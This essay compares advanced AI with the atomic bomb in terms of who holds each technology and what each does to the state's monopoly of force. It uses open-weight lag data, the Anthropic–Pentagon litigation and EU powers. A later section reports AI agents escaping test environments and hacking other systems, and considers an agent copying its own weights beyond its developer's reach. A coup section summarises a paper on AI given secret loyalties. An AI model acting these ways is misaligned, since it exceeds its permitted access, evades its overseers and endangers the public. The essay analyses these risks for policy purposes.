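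Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases, and AI may spread faster than machine tools did. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) agrees with Ding that broad technologies have often mattered more than particular weapons, but it also describes how a country could benefit from AI before its whole economy had changed. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and missile submarines, which are safe only because they are hard to find, might no longer be safe. If that happened, a lead in one area of research would weaken deterrence, which is the only thing the bomb does reliably.

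### Steam and electricity

AI's wide range of uses helps it on the first test but may count against it on the second, which requires a carrier group. When merchants, priests, generals and tax collectors all use a technique, it tends to strengthen each of them in their existing work, so AI may have no carrier group of its own. The bomb also lacks one, partly because it has so few uses.

Mill owners, for example, used steam to drive looms, and railway companies used it to carry freight. Armies travelled to war on the same railways. In 1841 the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship belonging to the British East India Company, towed warships up shallow channels near Canton that sailing ships could not have managed on their own. Steam presses printed cheap newspapers and Bibles. Any explanation of the nineteenth century has to include steam, but the people who gained power from it were industrialists,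 officers, officials and publishers. The engineers who built the engines sometimes became rich, usually by owning firms.

Electricity's uses were at least as broad, and it served opposite political systems. Lenin said in 1920 that communism was Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country, while American companies were selling electric refrigerators. Electricity also took a long time to change the economy. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. At first, owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. Pruet and colleagues think people may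 be making the same mistake with AI.

Mann treats both technologies as part of industrial capitalism. Giddens gave industrialism its own category, but it covers machines in general, not steam or electricity in particular. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with industrialisation, as Dwarkesh Patel does. It argues that the concentration of factory ownership was more destabilising than the factories themselves. Mann could easily agree, since ownership is economic power.

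Electricity did briefly produce something like a carrier group. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three quarters of the private electricity industry in the United States. They fought hard against regulation and paid for a long publicity campaign that extended to newspapers and school textbooks. Congress passed a law against them in 1935, and regulators broke most of them up over the following years. They were an unusually strong case of economic power because they owned the supply.

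These precedents make it unlikely that breadth alone could turn AI into a new source of social power. But AI differs from electricity in one way that could matter. A company that runs a large AI model can sell the same system to a campaign, an insurer, an army and a tax office, and can change how it behaves for all of them with a single update. Electricity needed a different machine for each use, and separate industries made the trams, lamps and looms. A power company could cut off a newspaper's supply but could not alter what the newspaper printed.

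## Who can hold the bomb, and who can hold advanced AI?

A company that runs an AI model can change it for every customer at once, but this gives it much less power if customers can download the model or get one nearly as good elsewhere. Whether AI could have an equivalent of a carrier group therefore depends partly on who holds it. Holding a bomb is a fairly simple idea, because the government that made a warhead nearly always owns it, guards it and decides whether to use it. With AI, these roles are often split between organisations.

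### Why only states have held the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. No company, church or armed group has ever had one. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The United States and Russia own almost 86 percent of the total. North Korea has the smallest arsenal, with perhaps 60 warheads.

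The main reason is that the material is hard to produce. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent, while weapon designers usually want more than 90 percent. The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by a tiny difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside reactors. To extract it, a country needs a plant that can dissolve intensely radioactive used fuel behind thick shielding.

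Knowledge is a much smaller obstacle. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory found that a few young physicists without access to secrets could produce a credible bomb design. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, trained scientists and an interest in nuclear weapons. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where it looked for uranium. It made sarin but never came close to making a bomb.

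There are also few plants to watch. The appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter lists 23 significant enrichment plants in 14 countries, and some are idle. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that reactors, centrifuges and scientists are hard to move across borders unnoticed. In October 2003, for example, Western officials diverted a German-owned ship to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The parts came from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

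This surveillance has failed at times. Inspectors and intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's enrichment programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Enriched uranium is also much easier to hide than the plant that produced it. In May 2025 Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites that June and again in early 2026, and by March 2026 the material was no longer under international safeguards.

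Congress added a legal barrier almost immediately with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The new Atomic Energy Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country, along with every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Nobody could possess the material, or make or acquire an atomic weapon, without the commission's permission. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for weapons, and anyone who passed on secret data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Companies could still do much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from 1946, but the government owned the reactors and the plutonium.

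Congress relaxed these rules in 1954 so that private utilities could build nuclear power stations. But *42 U.S.C. § 2131*, which dates from that revision, still requires anyone who possesses a reactor or a plant for making fissile material to have a licence.

It is hard to say how much of the states' monopoly on the bomb comes from physics and how much from law. Urenco, which the British and Dutch governments co-own with two German utilities, enriches uranium in four countries, so a company can run the hardest part of the process. A large industrial firm could probably have built a bomb by the 1960s if its government had allowed it. But governments could enforce a ban because they had so few plants to watch. Timing also helped in the United States, where the government had paid for the Manhattan Project's factories, so Congress did not have to take them from private owners.

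The most important rules between states come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The five members that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise not to transfer one to "any recipient whatsoever". The other members promise not to acquire one, and they accept inspections by the IAEA. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to forbid private groups from making or acquiring nuclear weapons.

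South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but did not admit to having had them until March 1993. IAEA inspectors then compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the uranium that remained, and found no sign that any was missing. They could check South Africa's account because making a bomb takes a measurable amount of scarce material.

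Even a bomb can be in one state while another controls its use, and the state that can authorise its use has a better claim to be its holder. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 American bombs are at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain, but those governments cannot use them without the American president's permission. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had well over a thousand strategic warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine sent the last of the warheads to Russia in 1996.

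### Five ways to hold an AI model

An organisation can hold AI in at least five senses. It can train a model, possess the model's weights, own the computers, decide who gets access, or use the model.

Companies train most advanced AI models. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. The strongest models now come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai are some months behind. A Swiss public consortium has also trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But no government has trained a model that competes with the best commercial ones.

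A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Someone who steals the weights has the model, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to make the plutonium. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's information in 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, while Moonshot and Z.ai publish theirs. Anyone who downloads published weights can keep them indefinitely and retrain the model, and Klyman and Piliero note that removing its safeguards this way is easy and cheap. Inspectors verified that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons, but they could not verify in the same way that a company had deleted a model, because the company could have kept a copy on a few hard drives.

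People who download a model's weights without its full data recipe can adapt the model, but they depend on its developer for a successor. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe, which the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which trains competing models. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. Google holds AI in nearly every sense, since it trains models and owns the machines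 that run them. Anthropic controls its models but could not run them for long if its cloud providers cut off its access.

A developer decides who can use a closed model and can change that decision later, but it cannot reverse a decision to publish a model's weights. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the company had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Until it released them on that date, Moonshot could have cut off any customer. Afterwards, it could still refuse to serve people on its own computers, but it could no longer stop them from running the model elsewhere.

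Use is by far the most widespread of the five. OpenAI alone serves around one billion people. Most of them have access only on the company's terms, because it can raise the price, change the model or close their accounts. Users can do more with AI, but the organisation that controls access gains power over other people. For closed models, that organisation is usually the developer.

Open weights give users more independence, but users still need computers that can run the model. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because it had run short of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond Moonshot's own machines. Kimi K3 is too large to run on a laptop, but a university or a medium-sized firm could host it on expensive servers.

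### What a few companies can keep

Cost is a strong reason to expect AI to stay in few hands. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The entire Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion in today's money. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. About half of the company's computing in 2025 served customers rather than making models, but very few organisations can afford even the other half.

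In the 1940s only a government would have paid that much for a weapon that might not work. Private investors now pay for AI because they expect to sell it, so its high cost limits how many organisations can train the best models but does not restrict the technology to states.

The leading developers also do not control most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The machines are at least concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But chips are much harder to track than enriched uranium. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers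 moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

Companies can also limit who gets to use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The concern had a basis, since AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The restriction gave a private company power over others, because it chose which organisations would get the best available help with their defences while everyone else had to wait.

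On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A company that holds a model back can lose customers to a rival, a commercial pressure the United States did not face when it kept the bomb to itself.

AI companies keep some models internal. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees reportedly no longer believe the companies can release them safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

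If the companies did this, their hold on AI would be much closer to a government's hold on the bomb. The same organisation would train the model, possess it, control access to it and be its only user. It would still rent most of its computers, which is a weakness no nuclear state has. It would also need income, perhaps from selling older models or whatever the secret one helped it make.

### How quickly others catch up

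The evidence that advanced AI spreads comes mainly from open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months across the open-weight models released since early 2026.

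The lag does not seem to be shrinking steadily. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights appeared. The lag also grows every day until somebody publishes a better model, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by December.

In cybersecurity, open-weight models are further behind. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four months on short tasks and seven months on longer ones that resemble a real attack. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

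An AI model can be months behind the best models and still be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but not yet delivered to users. A weaker model was enough because the attacker only had to finish before the updates reached users.

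How much the lag matters therefore depends on the use. Companies competing for customers, or armies trying to outwit each other, may care a great deal about being three months ahead, but a slightly older model is usually good enough for writing letters or analysing a budget. Where a model can do serious harm once it reaches a certain level, the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. This is the best argument for restricting a model like Mythos Preview. If the cybersecurity lag stays at about half a year, the chosen organisations have about that long to repair their software before anyone can download a similar model.

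All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Axios is right about what Anthropic and OpenAI have in their labs, the gap between the best model anyone can download and the best model that exists is wider than these figures show, perhaps much wider.

Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than advanced AI. Britain tested its first bomb seven years after the United States did, and China nineteen years after. More than eighty years on, only nine states have nuclear weapons. But a crude bomb keeps its value, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, while an open-weight model from 2024 is hardly worth running today.

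Some of the spread may come from the closed models themselves through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer can collect these by asking the stronger model a very large number of questions. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique.

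Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies need continued access to American models to stay close behind, and the lag would grow if American companies stopped selling their best ones. If Chinese developers mostly rely on their own research, withholding those models would make less difference. Their progress with so small a share of the world's computing power fits either account.

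Distillation also allows people who pay to use a model to train a rival of their own from its answers, although the rival is usually weaker. By contrast, a customer who buys electricity from a nuclear power station does not acquire any of the reactor's plutonium.

Congress could try to restrict model weights as it restricted plutonium in 1946, when none was in private hands. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban now would come too late for the models that people around the world have already downloaded, and it would not bind Chinese developers, who make the best open models. It could still slow the spread of later models in the United States.

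### Agents that leave their test environments

In August 2007 American airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The air force's failure was alarming, but the warheads did nothing in that time. A warhead's holder can lose or misuse it, and somebody else can steal it, but it cannot act or leave by itself.

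AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating computers, can do things nobody told them to do. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself.

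The developer of such an agent may hold it in most of the five senses. The developer trained the model, possesses the weights, decides who gets access and may be the only user. But it is not deciding what the agent does when the agent enters somebody else's network. A company can therefore have everything else and still lack control over its agent's behaviour, whereas a government that had the warhead, the codes and an obedient crew had full control of the bomb.

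People have always exercised power through soldiers and officials who might disobey, and Mann's definition of military power allows for that. But weapons such as cannons could not disobey. If a tool can act against its holder's wishes, knowing who owns it is no longer enough to tell who has power.

An AI agent that leaves its test environment can still be under its developer's control. It can reach other systems over a network while the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the developer can stop it by shutting down the job if somebody notices. On a strict view, whoever can reliably stop an agent holds it, so a company that has not noticed what its agent is doing holds it less securely than the company thinks.

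The harder case would be an agent that copied its own weights onto computers elsewhere. Its developer would still have the original but could not switch off the copy. The owners of those computers could, if they found it. Until then, nobody would control the copy, even though everyone would know who had developed the agent. The developer might well be liable for the damage, as the owner of an escaped tiger is in English law, but liability would not restore its control over the copy.

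## What do the bomb and AI do to the state's monopoly of force?

When an AI agent breaks into someone else's network, people expect the state to deal with whoever is responsible, because modern states claim to decide who may use force and against whom. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Max Weber defined the state as "a human community" that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a given territory.

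Under Weber's definition, a state successfully claims the sole right to decide who may use force, which it can do even if its citizens own many weapons. Americans own more guns than there are Americans, but the United States still qualifies because its laws determine when people may fire those guns and its police and courts usually enforce the laws. Mann thought the definition too demanding, since many states in history never disarmed their nobles. In his second volume he required only that some organised force back a state's rules.

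A state's monopoly of force depends on who has the means of violence (the weapons and the people trained to use them), who may authorise their use, and who has to cooperate before anything happens. These can be different people. In March 1920, for example, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Kapp had the means of violence in the capital, but the elected government, which had fled, still had the authority. Most senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and workers went on strike across the country. He gave up after four days.

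### The bomb at home

The bomb left the means of force with states, because nobody else has managed to make one. In most nuclear states, it narrowed authority over its use to one leader or a handful. It also reduced the number of people who must cooperate to use force, though not to zero. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

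Nuclear weapons can threaten other states, but they are nearly useless for ruling a population at home, because a government rarely wants to destroy its own cities. To make people pay their taxes or leave a public square, it needs someone who can arrest them.

In April 1961, four retired generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. France had a nuclear device ready for testing in the Algerian Sahara and set it off on 25 April, possibly to keep it away from the plotters. Neither side could have used it to govern Algiers. The revolt collapsed largely because conscripts who had heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios would not follow the generals.

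Inside its own territory, a nuclear state depends on soldiers and police being willing to follow orders about as much as any other state does. China had been a nuclear power for almost 25 years when its government used soldiers and tanks to clear Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead his troops into Beijing and went to prison, but other commanders obeyed.

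### Does AI arm small groups or governments?

Unlike the bomb, AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. The political scientist James Fearon considers this a greater threat than war between great powers. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Most contributors use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean a system that can do a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy.

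Fearon doubts that AGI would let one state disarm the others. To do that safely, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons on the first attempt, using a plan it had never tested under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from computer networks. So even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that a government might still attack first if it wrongly believed a rival would soon be able to disarm it.

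Fearon worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or run propaganda campaigns that turn a society against itself. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, similarly forecasts that AI will greatly lower the barriers to cyberattacks and biological weapons by 2027. The barriers to hacking have already fallen a long way, as cheap attacks on Firefox by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 showed.

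Biological weapons also require laboratory work, which is harder to get from a chatbot than advice. But expert advice may be what some groups lack. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that later released sarin in Tokyo, sprayed anthrax from a roof in the city in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died.

The opposite view is that AI mostly strengthens governments. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 11 March 2026) that AI gives everyone more leverage on what they already have, and that governments already have a monopoly of violence. Much of the surveillance he fears is legal in the United States but has been impractical, because no agency has enough people to watch every camera or read every message.

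Patel estimates that the country has 100 million security cameras. If a model examined one frame from each every ten seconds, the processing would cost about $30 billion a year. He expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold every year, which would cut the cost to $300 million within two years.

His estimate covers the cost of watching the video, but not of obtaining it from the shops and householders who own most cameras. Governments also have police who can act on what the cameras show. A private group that bought the same software could use it to blackmail or ambush someone, but it could not lawfully arrest them and would have to hide from the police.

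Fearon and Patel may both be right, because destroying things and ruling people are different abilities. A small group with a deadly pathogen could kill thousands but could not collect taxes or settle disputes, so it would break the state's laws without replacing the state. If such attacks became common, though, people might doubt that the state's claim to a monopoly of force was successful.

If dangerous AI spread to small groups, governments would have a strong reason to watch everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if a technology ever made mass destruction easy, civilisation might survive only with extremely effective policing and surveillance. The spread of dangerous AI could therefore strengthen the state's monopoly of force.

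### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 two American courts faced the question of who may authorise the use of AI in war. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed military customers to use the models to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

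In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. He was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

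Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, which he accused of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". That evening OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

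Anthropic had much less of a veto than Hegseth suggested. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, and it had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon and its contractors ran their own copies of Claude, which Anthropic could not see into, alter or shut down. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's better evidence was about Anthropic's attitude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said the company's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

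A supplier that runs a service itself can veto a state's military use of it. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend SpaceX's Starlink internet service to the Crimean coast for an attack on the Russian fleet, and Ukraine could not overrule him.

### Two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

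On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law that covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought Anthropic's motives were probably noble but held that they did not matter. Anthropic said it had no remote switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

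Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor openly insisting on its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the Washington judges said they did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower one. But Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the Washington majority found that it excluded the company for rejecting a contract term.

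On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases.

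Neither court gave Anthropic authority over the use of force. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling lets it end its contracts lawfully. The courts disagreed about how far a government may punish a company that will not sell on its terms. But the majority in Washington identified a lasting problem. When an army relies on AI it does not train, someone else decides how the next model will behave.

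### Ben Thompson and Patel

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks no government could accept that situation for long. Amodei had said in January that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published on 2 March 2026. He argued that law ultimately depends on somebody with the force to impose it, and that nuclear weapons change what even the strongest state can do. The United States could bomb Iran, but North Korea's weapons make an attack there much more dangerous.

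Thompson argued that if AI is that powerful, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the American military. In his view, either the company accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys it or removes its leader. Thompson said he did not want Anthropic destroyed. He agreed that elected leaders should make such decisions, but his argument does not depend on democracy, because he was predicting what people with guns will tolerate.

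Patel replied nine days later. He agreed that the Pentagon could reasonably refuse Anthropic's terms, since no army should let a supplier cut off something it depends on, but he objected to the attempt to ruin the company. He argued that a bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation, with thousands of uses across the economy. By Thompson's reasoning, nineteenth-century governments could have seized any factory and destroyed any manufacturer who disobeyed. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including the bomb, but free societies regulated those weapons and left most of industry in private hands.

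His other argument was that Anthropic has several competitors, so the Pentagon could go elsewhere. He conceded that if only one organisation could ever build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private company. But he expects many companies to be able to build them, and he says this is his main disagreement with people who want the government to take control.

Governments have controlled industry more tightly than Patel suggests. In 1915 Britain's new Ministry of Munitions began taking control of private engineering works, limiting their profits and stopping workers from leaving without permission. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, though the Supreme Court made him give it back. Industrialisation is therefore a precedent for emergency state control as well as for private ownership.

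Some history also counts against Thompson's view. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company had a larger army than Britain did. Parliament let the company keep that army for decades under growing supervision, and took over its territory and troops only after the Indian rebellion of 1857. States have tolerated private armies, mostly far from home, when the armies were useful and their owners accepted some control.

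The events of 2026 support Patel's point about competitors better than Thompson's prediction. Thompson says current models are obviously not powerful enough to rival the American military, so his argument is about a future company. The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic within a day. By April, according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. A government does not treat a rival it intends to destroy this way, although it might treat a company with a long lead over everyone else differently.

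Competition weakens a company's hold over the government, but it also means that a company's refusal to help the government protects citizens less. Patel expects that by 2028 a government could use open-weight models for mass surveillance, even if Anthropic and OpenAI refused to help. He concludes that only laws and political norms can prevent this. He also opposes a broad new AI regulator, because he thinks a government could use vague terms such as "autonomy risk" to punish companies whose models refuse its orders.

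### The European Union's powers

The European Union has set up the kind of regulator Patel fears. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after the two companies' agents had escaped from test environments.

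The Commission has power over these companies without a monopoly of force. It has no army or police, and it relies on national authorities to collect unpaid fines. Companies obey it mainly because they want to sell to about 450 million people, so it has less influence over models that never go on sale. Some lawyers also argue that the law's research exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped.

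The law also excludes AI systems intended only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission can therefore regulate the model a European hospital buys, but not how a member state's army uses a similar one. European governments have kept the kind of authority over military use that Hegseth demanded.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would give companies a formal role. They argue that ordinary arms control cannot work for AI, because military and civilian systems are often identical and inspectors would have to look into both. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. States would still decide when to fight, but they and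 the companies would together define what counts as a military system.

### Who would have to take part in a coup?

Anyone with the authority to give an order still needs other people to carry it out. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that most soldiers in a coup want to avoid fighting one another, so they join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore rush to capture radio stations. If they can make success look certain, the rest of the army may go along.

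Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems did enough of that work, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power without persuading soldiers and civil servants to help. The paper is concerned with systems better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It argues that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI companies, and that such a coup could happen in an established democracy.

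They describe three dangers. First, governments might build AI systems that obey only the person in charge. A president who commanded robot soldiers would not have to worry, as the generals in Algiers did, that the troops would hear a radio appeal and disobey. Second, someone might give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. The army would believe that its machines obeyed the law until they began following someone else's orders. Third, a few people might have sole access to the most powerful systems. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models for internal use, few outsiders would know what those models could do.

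There is some evidence that armies are starting to need fewer people. The American corps that used Maven in exercises did its targeting with a tiny fraction of the people it took during the invasion of Iraq, which leaves far fewer people who could object to a target. But the people no longer needed were analysts, and a government that wants to hold a city still needs people on the streets. Patel expects AI to do 99 percent of the work in the army, the government and business within 20 years, with robots as soldiers. He gives no calculation for this, and armed robots are still a long way from replacing infantry on patrol in a hostile city.

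People would also have to keep the machines running by supplying electricity, maintaining data centres and providing spare parts for robots. These workers could strike, as German workers did against Kapp, but they would be fewer than the members of a modern army, and a ruler could guard or replace them more easily.

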